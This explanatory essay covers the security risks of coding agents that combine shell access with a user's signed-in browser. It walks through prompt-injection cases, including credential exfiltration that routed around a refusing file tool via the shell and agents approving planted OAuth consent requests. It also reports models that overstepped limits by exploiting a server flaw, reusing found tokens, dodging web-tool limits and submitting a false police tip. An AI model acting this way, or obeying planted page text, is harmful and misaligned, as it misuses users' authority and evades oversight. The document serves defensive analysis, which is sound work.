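# Combined Privileges: Coding Agents with Access to a User's Logged-In Browser

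## How a coding agent gets into a signed-in browser

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to do programming work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. All three can now use a web browser, and Claude Code and Codex can use the developer's own browser, which is already signed in to email, code hosting and company systems. Such an agent has combined privileges, meaning it can run code on the developer's machine and act on websites under the developer's name. The security problems of these agents come mostly from having both abilities at once. Understanding those problems requires some knowledge of how an agent runs and how a website recognises its users.

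### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as one prompt. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for one user request.

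In Anthropic's example of Claude Code fixing a failing test, the agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. In each round, the agent sends the model the material from earlier rounds. By the end, the prompt contains one sentence from the developer and perhaps thousands of lines the developer didn't write.

The agent's commands run under the developer's user account. Operating systems mostly grant access by account, so a program the agent starts can open whatever the developer can open, including other projects, personal documents and the keys to servers and repositories. Anthropic describes Claude Code's terminal access as "Any command you could run". Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* starts from the same fact about Codex.

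Harnesses limit this access by asking the user to approve actions and by running commands in a sandbox, where the operating system enforces tighter limits. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder, and use the internet only if the user allows it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, where sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Anthropic notes that without the sandbox, a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

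These sandboxes don't cover all of an agent's tools. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol) have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox also restricts only shell commands, while file tools and MCP servers run directly on the host unless the user puts the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure. Claude Code and Cursor both provide their browser controls through MCP servers, so a developer can block all internet access for the agent's shell commands and the agent can still use websites through the browser.

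### Sessions, origins and the same-origin policy

HTTP treats each request as separate, so a website needs a way to recognize a user who has already logged in. CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, from a university textbook on computer security, describes the usual method. After a correct login, the server generates a session token and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site, and the server treats any request with a valid token as the user's. The user enters the password and second factor only at login, and the cookie authenticates requests until the session ends. The cookie does not indicate whether the user or a program initiated a request.

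An origin is a web page's scheme, host and port, such as https, app.example.com and 443. Browsers use origins to keep sites apart, but cookies follow a looser rule. http.dev's *HTTP Cookies* explains that browsers match cookies by host name and path and ignore the port. Two test servers on ports 3000 and 8000 of a developer's machine are different origins that receive the same cookies. A server can also set a cookie for a parent domain, so that one login works across several of a company's subdomains. Browsers reject cookies set for a whole top-level domain like .com, because any .com site could then set cookies for every other.

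The browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading pages of another. For example, the developer might have webmail open in one tab and a dubious forum in the next. Without the policy, a script on the forum page could request the inbox with the developer's cookie attached and read the reply. The policy makes the browser withhold that reply from the script.

The same-origin policy still lets a page send requests to other origins, such as through a form or a link, and the browser may attach the other site's cookies, depending on the restrictions that site has set on them. The policy also doesn't separate content within an origin. On a code-hosting site, a stranger's comment and the owner's repository settings can share the same scheme, host and port. Finally, the policy restricts scripts in pages, but a user can still read a message in one tab and retype it in another.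 An agent operating a browser can do the same by taking text from one origin into its prompt and then typing into a page from another. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read anything across origins.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the agent reads content containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. This is possible because the agent loop puts the developer's request, source files and the text of web pages into one prompt. Bolin describes roles in the prompt that indicate how much weight the model should give each message, but these roles only guide the model and do not restrict what it can do next. An attacker needs no flaw in the browser or the website, only a place to leave text where the agent will read it, such as a forum post, an email or a code comment. Anthropic writes in *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*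 that its safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

### Four kinds of connection

What an agent can do as the user depends mostly on which browser profile it uses. A profile stores one browser user's cookies, logins, history and extensions. Developers connect agents to browsers in four ways, which differ in whose profile the agent gets.

With a fresh isolated profile, the harness starts a separate browser that has no history. Playwright, Microsoft's toolkit for automating browsers, has such a mode for agents. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, each session starts without saved state and writes nothing to disk, so the agent starts signed out of every website. It still browses from the developer's computer, so it can open an app running there, and probably also internal pages that rely on the office network instead of a login.

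Full isolation is available but is not the usual setting. By default, Playwright gives agents a dedicated profile for each project, which keeps cookies and logins between sessions. Google's agent tools for Chrome also use a dedicated profile by default, and a temporary one on request. Neither default profile contains the developer's everyday logins, but a developer who signs in to a site there once may well leave the agent signed in for later sessions. Playwright can also load a saved login into an isolated session, so an isolated session can still be signed in.

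A browser built into the coding tool, with its window next to the code, works in much the same way. Cursor's browser keeps cookies and site storage between agent sessions, separately for each workspace (Cursor, *Browser*). The pane in Claude Code's desktop app starts with a clean profile and none of the user's saved logins, though the user can sign in to sites there (Anthropic, *Desktop application*). Anthropic extended the pane from previews of local apps to outside sites in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026*).

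Built-in browsers start out empty, but they tend to accumulate logins and may share a lot with the user's own browser after a month. In June 2026, OpenAI's *In-app browser* still ruled out sign-in, cookies and extensions. By July, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* listed sign-in, autofill, password management and extensions among the features, though the browser's state remained separate from the user's Chrome profile. Anthropic's Cowork, a product for delegating longer tasks that is in the same desktop app as Claude Code, lets the user import cookies from an everyday browser. The user can choose which sites to include, but all are selected by default, with banking, email and sign-in providers labelled at the top of the list. The separate browser then has the user's login for every site left selected. Similarly, Nous Research's Hermes agent can, if the user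 opts in, work in a managed copy of the everyday profile, including its logins.

Developers want agents in their own signed-in browsers for fairly ordinary reasons, which Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* describes. Internal tools often sit behind single sign-on or a company VPN, and an agent that tries to sign in by itself often fails. Some bugs appear only halfway through a complicated checkout, and developers don't want to write out those steps for an agent. In Google's example, the developer has a company's staging dashboard (a private test copy of a live system) open in the next tab, and the tooltip on one point of a chart does not appear. An agent inside the developer's browser can find that element, run a script to look for the conflict and go back to the source code. In a fresh browser it would probably get no further than the login form.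 Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* adds two-factor sign-in and pages that depend on an installed extension.

Some of the demand is for work other than debugging. One of OpenAI's sample requests is to update a Salesforce account from call notes. Anthropic says Claude Code can work in Google Docs, Gmail and Notion without a separate API connection to each. It also says the agent can fill web forms from a local file and save data it extracts from pages to disk.

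A browser extension gives the agent access to the profile the user works in every day. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome opens new tabs and shares the browser's login state, so Claude Code can reach any site the user is already signed in to. It pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and hands over to the user. OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension is meant for sites like LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal tools. At installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, use the page debugger, read browsing history from all signed-in devices and communicate with programs on the computer. Codex then asks the user to approve each site, but this limit is set by Codex, and Chrome has already given the extension access to every site.

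The remaining way in is a debugging connection to a browser that is already running. Chrome's remote debugging interface lets another program inspect and control the browser. Google says an agent that attaches to the user's active browser this way can access all the data in the profile, including open tabs, session storage, local storage, cookies and anything else page scripts can read. The agent also gets pages in the state the developer left them, such as a half-finished checkout. A developer can select a failing network request in Chrome's own tools and ask the agent to investigate it.

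Harris's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (March 2025) reported that attackers were increasingly using remote debugging to extract cookies. Chrome would therefore ignore its two remote debugging switches on the default profile from version 136. Google introduced a new route for coding agents on 11 December 2025 in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*. With this route, remote debugging stays off until the user enables it, and Chrome shows a permission dialog for every connection request and displays a banner while the connection lasts. According to Vaughan's *Codex for Chrome*, OpenAI released the Codex extension on 7 May 2026.

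Vendors steer routine work away from the user's own profile. OpenAI recommends the in-app browser first for local servers and public pages, and Anthropic recommends its clean pane for sites that do not need the user's identity. Google advises connecting a personal browser only to agents the user trusts because, as its *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* explains, an agent with an authenticated session "can effectively act on your behalf".

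## What the two privileges add up to

Google's warning concerns the browser, but a coding agent connected to one can also run commands under the developer's user account. Both privileges are forms of ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to all of a program's actions without being specified for each one. When the agent deletes a folder, the operating system checks which account the command runs under, but not whether the developer's request had anything to do with that folder. When the agent presses a button on a website, the browser attaches the developer's cookie and the website checks it. The task itself, such as "find out why this test fails", exists only in the prompt, which neither the operating system nor the website has access to. OpenAI's guide for security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), likewise states that a valid credential "does not inherently establish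 which specific actions are authorized".

*We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security vendor Token ran into this problem with its own agent. The agent opens pages, sets filters and fills in forms inside Token's product, within the user's session. The server couldn't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Token had written both the application and the agent, so it was able to fix this by making the agent identify itself and giving it read-only dashboards. A developer who points an agent at a customer database or a cloud console can't change how those services work.

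Giving a program this much access goes against an old rule of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires and have no access by default. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that coding agents routinely reverse this default. A newly installed agent gets the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and then reads repositories and issue trackers that contain text written by strangers. They recount that in late 2026 a defense contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrative credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the internal network to an outside website.

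### What each privilege gives alone

An agent with a shell but no browser can read the developer's source code, documents and keys, change or delete files, and start programs. If it has internet access, it can also use the keys it finds. If the sandbox blocks internet access, the agent can still do damage, but it can't send what it reads anywhere except to the model.

An agent with a signed-in browser but no shell can read the developer's email and the company's dashboards, and it can send, post, approve and delete things there under the developer's name. It can also carry text from one site to another, which the same-origin policy does not prevent. It can't run programs or search files on the computer.

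An agent with both privileges can do two further things. It can run local commands because of something it read on a web page, so anyone who can email the developer or comment on a repository can write text that may be read by a program with shell access. It can also send local files out through a signed-in site. An agent whose sandbox blocks internet access for commands can still read a private file and type its contents into a web form without breaking any sandbox or browser rule. Vendors advertise moving data in both directions. Claude Code, for example, can fill in web forms from a local file and save data from web pages to disk.

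In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the software developer Simon Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration in which a web page led a coding agent to take credentials from a developer's project and send them out through its browser. The security firm PromptArmor had the agent, Google's Antigravity, read a page with hidden text in it. Antigravity's file tools refused to open the file that held the credentials, but the shell had no such restriction, so the agent used that instead. The browser tool's default list of approved domains included a service where anyone can receive data. Google listed data theft and code execution through its browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix.

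That attack didn't need a signed-in session. Signed-in sites make the problem harder, because the developer wants the agent to reach them and many also host strangers' accounts. Approving a domain doesn't control which account on it receives the data. In January 2026, PromptArmor got Anthropic's Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork limited outgoing traffic to certain domains, but Anthropic's was one of them.

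### The tooltip on the staging dashboard

In Google's example, a chart tooltip fails to appear on a staging dashboard. The dashboard is behind the company's sign-in, so the developer connects the agent to their everyday browser profile.

The agent now has more access than it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the profile is signed in to 12 sites, including the dashboard. Each site is a context, meaning a place where content comes from or actions take effect, and the developer's computer is a thirteenth. The agent can read something in any context and then act on it in any of the other 12, so information can move along 13 × 12 = 156 directed paths.

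The tooltip task needs two contexts, the dashboard and the computer, and two paths between them. The agent has to take what it sees on the dashboard to the source code, and what it learns from the source code back to the dashboard, perhaps as a script that tests its guess. The task doesn't need the other 154 paths.

A signed-in browser alone would have 12 × 11 = 132 of the paths. The shell adds 24 more, half from a site to the computer and half from the computer to a site. These 24 exist only because one agent has both privileges, and they include the two that the task needs. The developer therefore can't solve the problem by giving up the shell or the browser, because the agent then couldn't fix the tooltip in one session.

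The count is crude because it treats a path from a calendar to a music service as equal to a path from the inbox to the shell, and it leaves out every public page the agent might open. But it shows how quickly access grows. With 24 signed-in sites instead of 12, there would be 25 × 24 = 600 paths, and the task would still need only two of them.

### "No worse than a terminal"

Some developers would reply that the 12 sites were never out of the agent's reach. A member of the team behind Chrome DevTools for agents makes a moderate form of this case in *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post that does not speak for Google. The author describes the risk of connecting a local browser as "comparable to giving a tool terminal access", and thinks that anyone who lets a package installer run scripts on their machine has already accepted a similar level of trust. The author adds that this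 doesn't mean there is no risk. A stricter version of the argument, on which the browser adds nothing at all, would go like this:

1. A coding agent runs commands under the developer's user account.
2. A program running under that account can read the file in which the browser stores its cookies.
3. Anyone who has a site's session cookie can act as the developer on that site.
4. So an agent with a shell can already act as the developer on every signed-in site.
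5. So connecting the agent to the browser gives it nothing new.

This argument is most persuasive for an agent without a sandbox. An attacker who takes over such an agent controls a program with all the developer's access, and the lack of a browser connection would probably only slow them down.

Many agents do have a sandbox, however. By default, Codex's sandboxed commands can read files almost anywhere but have no internet access, so a command might be able to open the cookie file but couldn't present a cookie to any website. The browser connection works outside the sandbox, so it gives the agent access to 12 websites that its shell could not reach. For agents that run inside a sandbox, Google's setup guide has the developer start a second Chrome with its own data folder. That agent doesn't get the everyday logins.

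Chrome encrypts the cookies it stores, so a program that reads the cookie file also needs the key to use them. A program with a debugging connection doesn't need the key, because the running browser returns all its cookies in usable form, including those it hides from scripts in web pages.

The Chrome team acts as if local programs don't already have easy access to the data in a user's browser. When a developer starts Chrome with an open debugging port, any program on the machine can connect to it without a password. But connections to the everyday profile go through Chrome's permission dialog, and each approval lapses when the tool disconnects. When users asked for approvals that last, the team answered that it saw no simple way to do this without letting any program on the machine "easily access your data in Chrome".

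Even if the agent gains no new rights, the argument leaves out who can influence it. A package installer runs code from an author whose package the developer chose, whereas an agent that reads an inbox through the browser takes in text from anyone who knows the address, and may follow it. The post's author places the serious danger from prompt injection in fleets of unattended agents, and pictures local work as one person supervising one agent and noticing when something goes wrong. That seems optimistic when a single request can take hundreds of rounds.

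A live session also gives the agent more than a cookie would. The agent works in the developer's own browser and on the developer's network, with the second-factor login already completed and each page as the developer left it. Opening an incognito-style partition for the agent in the same browser would not protect the other 11 sites. The author's team built such partitions, with separate cookies, so that agents could test an application as two users at once, but the author warns that any program with a debugging connection can attach to all of them.

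The remaining claim concerns the worst case, in which a determined attacker fully controls an unsandboxed agent and finds a way to reach the developer's sessions. Agents mostly go wrong in more ordinary ways. An agent that misunderstands a request could easily press the wrong button on an open page, but it will not decrypt a cookie store by mistake.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a well-known rule of thumb: an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If the agent follows instructions in the attacker's text, it can open the private data and send it out.

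One of his examples is a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that had all three features in a single tool. It could read issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request. Willison advises removing one of the features. Vendors who receive reports of such attacks usually block the route for sending data out, but a user who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to do this for them.

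The tooltip agent has all three features, and it would have them without a shell, because the signed-in browser already supplies private data, text from strangers and many ways to send a message. Checking for the trifecta therefore doesn't distinguish a browser agent from one that can also run commands. Willison's post is about data theft, and he doesn't discuss local commands there. An agent can follow a planted instruction to delete a folder or alter a build script without sending anything out. In June 2026 Willison praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing requests so that stolen data can't leave. This usual remedy wouldn't stop a command that does its harm on the developer's own machine.

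Newer models are much harder to trick. In results Anthropic published in August 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, a setting in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any screening could catch a malicious package whose installation looks like normal project setup. Even if we treat the attempts as independent, zero successes in 720 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

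Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The 720 attempts are evidence about likelihood, but combined privileges mainly increase the possible damage. A lower failure rate may also encourage developers to connect more sites.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its third feature. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

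- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under the supervision of a human or another reliable check. Deleting a file counts as changing state, so the rule covers much of the local harm that the trifecta leaves out.

Two of Meta's hypothetical agents resemble the two halves of a coding agent with a browser. One is a research assistant that visits arbitrary web pages and fills in forms, so it has [A] and [C]. Meta withholds [B] by running its browser in a sandbox with no preloaded session data. The other is an internal coder that runs code across a company's systems, so it has [B] and [C], and Meta filters everything it reads by who wrote it. An agent that does both jobs loses both protections, because it reads pages by unknown authors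 and has access to sensitive systems.

Under the rule, the tooltip agent needs supervision, but a human supervisor may miss dangerous actions. Willison reports that Anthropic's August results included a study of 1,053 paid testers in which each session included, partway through, a single permission prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic says that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions, which still lets about one in nine through. Meta itself notes that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

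The rule also doesn't measure how much of each property an agent has. An agent has property [B] whether it is signed in to the dashboard alone or to all 12 sites, but the number of paths rises from 2 to 156. A developer who applied only the Rule of Two would have no reason to prefer fewer paths.

A shell causes another difficulty because Meta applies the rule per session and treats an empty prompt as a fresh start, but an agent with a shell can leave files behind. Hegelich and colleagues describe "workspace poisoning", in which an attacker plants instructions or files in a project that later sessions will trust. Text from a web page could therefore influence an agent the next day, even if the agent never opens a browser in that session.

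### Harm without an attacker

Meta also says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Both can do harm even when nobody has planted any text. The clearest evidence is in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's web tool.

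Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details of the form submission. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model found a police tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

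In this case people had written a list of forbidden actions, and the harmful action wasn't on it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should be denied unless it is permitted is meant for this kind of oversight. Under ambient authority, the agent may instead do whatever nobody thought to forbid. The model also left the name and contact fields of the police form empty. On a site where the developer is signed in, the submission would have carried the developer's name.

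Two more of the cases involve credentials that a model came across while working. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

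Developers often want an agent to be persistent when it is fixing a bug. But suppose the chart with the missing tooltip won't load its data because the developer's account lacks a permission. A persistent agent with combined privileges can search 11 other signed-in sites and most of the disk for a way around that. If it finds a valid credential, the service will accept it, even if the developer would not have wanted the agent to use it.

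Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and says it knows of none in which customer data was at stake. Individual incidents like these don't show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic still responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and it acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. The developer with the tooltip can't cut off the agent's internet access, because the bug is on a live site behind a sign-in.

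## The agent as a confused deputy

Ambient authority caused problems long before agents or the web existed. The standard example is an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and the title became the name for this class of problem.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and Tymshare gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record them. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a license to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite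 the billing records.

Every part had worked as designed. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's own directory, people with good reasons to send output elsewhere couldn't. If it refused to write to SYSX, it would turn away users with legitimate access there, and the programmers had written the output code before the name SYSX existed. If it refused to write only to the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler for every other sensitive file. Hardy thinks the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license.

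Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its authorities to use. The compiler could now open the debugging file with the user's rights, so an attempt to overwrite the billing file would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not all of these concerned files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 ands and ors.

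Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the rights of whoever started it, and could not keep them apart. He also noted that the system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorize the writing. The user designated the billing file (chose it as the file to write), Tymshare supplied the authority to write to it, and nothing checked one against the other. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names an object and carries the right to use it.

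A coding agent in a signed-in browser has the same weakness. The developer's session supplies the authority, and a page that the agent reads can supply the name of an account, repository or address to use it on. Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's remark that the compiler "serves two masters" to coding harnesses, where the masters are the person who installed the agent and whichever web page or tool description it read last. This slightly overstates the web page's role, because its author has no authority to give the agent and only names a target. The part of Hardy's diagnosis that applies best here is therefore the separation of naming a target from authorizing its use.

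*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists some differences between agents and Hardy's case. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, its authority may pass through several people, companies and other agents, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, but an agent might follow planted text in one run and ignore it in the next, so someone has to measure how often it follows the text.

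### Request forgery and clickjacking

Browsers were confused deputies before agents used them. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookie for that site. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) gives the example of a flaw in Gmail in late 2007. It reports that an attacker used the flaw to add a filter that forwarded one man's email, and then took over his domain name, though a footnote adds that he later repudiated the incident.

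In such an attack, the malicious page chooses the target and the settings, and the user's cookie supplies the authority. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2013) traces the problem to ambient authority, because many sites assume that a request with the user's cookie must come from the user.

Websites now defend themselves by checking where a request comes from. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* describes the usual methods. A site can give each of its forms a token that an attacker's page can't guess, and reject submissions without it. It can check a header, set by the browser, that shows whether the request came from the site's own pages. It can also set its cookies so that the browser doesn't send them with some or all requests from other sites.

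These checks don't stop an agent, because it opens the site's own page and submits the site's own form. The form contains the right token, and the browser correctly reports a same-origin request and attaches the cookies. Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that tying a request to the genuine form can't distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

*Clickjacking* (2012), by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, describes an attack in which a malicious page lays an invisible Facebook "Like" button over an offer of a free iPad. When a signed-in user clicks the offer, Facebook receives a genuine click on a button the user didn't know was there. The paper's three clickjacking attacks succeeded between 43% and 98% of the time in online studies with 2,064 participants. An earlier demonstration by other researchers targeted the approval pages of OAuth, the protocol through which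 a user lets one service use their data on another.

The common defense against clickjacking is to forbid other sites from embedding a sensitive page in their own. This doesn't help when an agent opens the page in its own tab. Huang and colleagues also proposed that browsers confirm a user can fully see a sensitive button before a click counts. But an agent can have the whole page in its prompt and still press the button for a bad reason. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out social engineering, in which misleading text or pictures persuade someone to click a fully visible button. An agent that follows a web page's advice to approve something is closer to that case, and no check on what the browser displays would catch it.

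### Two definitions

Researchers now use Hardy's term in different senses. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) calls a browser agent a textbook confused deputy because it holds the user's sessions, and page content can induce it to use them against the user. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the threat similarly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Both stay close to Hardy's analysis, in which the fault is that authority and designation come from different sources.

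Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the term by a missing permission. They write R for the set of permissions in a system, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who gave the agent its task. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent has access for administrative work, and it runs the query. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions and adds that the deputy must act as a consequence of the user's request.

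Hardy's compiler is a confused deputy under both definitions, because the user who named the billing file had no right to write to it. The definitions give different results for an agent in its own user's browser. Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarize a discussion on a code-hosting site, and a stranger's comment there leads it to give the stranger access to a private repository. The developer is entitled to grant that access, so (user, target) ∈ R, and Siu and colleagues' definition doesn't apply. It can't apply on any other site in the developer's profile either, since the agent's permissions there are the developer's own. On Hardy's analysis the agent is a confused deputy, because it used the developer's authority to let in someone the stranger chose.

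Hardy's analysis fits this case better, and it also fits earlier web attacks. If the missing permission had to be the user's, request forgery and clickjacking would no longer count as confused deputy attacks, because the victim is entitled to do what the attacker wants done. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) lists both as prevalent examples. Under its formal definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every item the adversary wants to overwrite, either the adversary can't control what ends up there or the adversary could have written the same thing there directly. Neither condition holds in the repository example, because the stranger's comment determines who gets access and the stranger couldn't have granted that access directly.

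Rajani and colleagues also cover a case that Hardy's story doesn't, in which a program writes to exactly the object its user named but an adversary influences what it writes. For example, a developer might ask an agent to repair a specific configuration file, and text from a web page could still end up in that file.

The remedy depends on the definition. Siu and colleagues say that the deputy should act with the user's permissions instead of its own elevated ones, which would solve the salary case. An agent in the developer's browser already acts with the user's permissions, so a company that checked only for agents with more permissions than their users would find nothing wrong with it. If the fault is a mismatch, someone has to compare what the agent is about to act on with what the user asked for.

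Siu and colleagues count the repository case as an attack but classify it as indirect prompt injection. In their framework, this requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. The second condition lets an agent follow a website's recipe, including its oven temperature, but it causes trouble when the action serves the objective and the page picks the details. In one of their examples, a recipe page specifies which payment method the agent should use to buy the ingredients. They call this a violation of source authorization, while granting that the purchase serves the user's task. Yet under their formula for source authorization, any instruction whose action serves the task is authorized, so this one would be too. On Hardy's analysis, the mismatch is obvious because the page designates the payment method but the authority to use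 it comes from the user.

### An agent at the consent screen

Hossen measured how often such a mismatch ends in a completed action. The study tested browser agents, not coding agents, built on the open-source framework browser-use with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 as the model. A local web server gave each party its own host name, so the agent's browser treated the parties as separate origins. The server treated every request from that browser as coming from the signed-in user.

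In the consent scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. An attacker who controls part of that page has added a two-sentence note, written as routine workflow text, that links to a consent page on another origin. There, a third-party program requests access to the user's billing workspace, with a single button to approve the request. The user's task doesn't mention approving anything.

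The webhook scenario gives the agent more freedom. A webhook is an address where a service sends an account's events as they occur. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks shown in an integration guide, and a note in the guide supplies an address on an outside host. The user delegated the setup but never chose where the billing events should go. In both scenarios, the outsider's access would outlast the agent's session.

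Without a defense, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, 53 with the consent page and 20 with the webhook. The notes didn't tell the agent to disregard its task. In the consent runs, the agents' final answers reported the approval as work done for the user. The agents approved the request even though the consent page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" in all 53 runs and, in 10 of them, also asked the reader to review the request before approving.

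Hossen ran several controls to find out what the agents were responding to. In 92 runs with a harmless note in place of the planted one, no agent sent a request. This is weak evidence for the consent scenario, since the harmless version also lacked the link to the consent page. The harmless webhook guide kept its link to the settings page, and none of its 20 runs led to a registration. When the task in the consent scenario itself named the program and account, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the approval in all 19 runs that had no defense.

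In the near-miss control, the user's task authorized access to one account, but the consent page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in 5 of 5 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in none of 8, and its answers noted that the accounts didn't match. But it approved access in 8 of 8 runs when the task named no account. GPT-5.5 seems to detect when a page contradicts the task, but not to check whether the task authorized the action.

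Hossen tried to prevent these attacks by instructing Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. The agent still completed 7 of 10 consent attacks, and it now failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had requested. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is 35% to 93%. On an earlier version of the pages, which marked the planted note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded with the same instruction. Someone who tested only those pages would have concluded that the instruction nearly solved the problem.

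The figure of 73 out of 73 comes from scenarios that each used one direct, clearly visible note, with only 5 to 10 runs for each combination of model and setting, so it isn't a general success rate for this kind of attack. On the earlier pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct and in small print. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 10 of 10 runs with the first note and 4 of 10 with the second. In Anthropic's August tests, which used newer models and software that screened their actions, none of 720 attempts succeeded, so current products may do much better than Hossen's agents. They would still depend on the model or the harness to detect the mismatch, because the service can't.

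### The authority envelope

Hossen's solution is to let the service see it. Each action that grants access has a few identifying details. For a consent grant these are the program requesting access, the account, and the scope, meaning what the program may do there. For a webhook the only detail is the address. The authority envelope of a task is the set E of combinations that the user's task authorizes. The service completes a request r only if

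r ∈ E.

A request for a summary authorizes no grants, so the envelope E is empty and the service rejects every approval. E is also empty when the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup a guide lists, because that request names no address. The service receives E before the agent opens a page, so text on a page can change what the agent requests but not what the service accepts.

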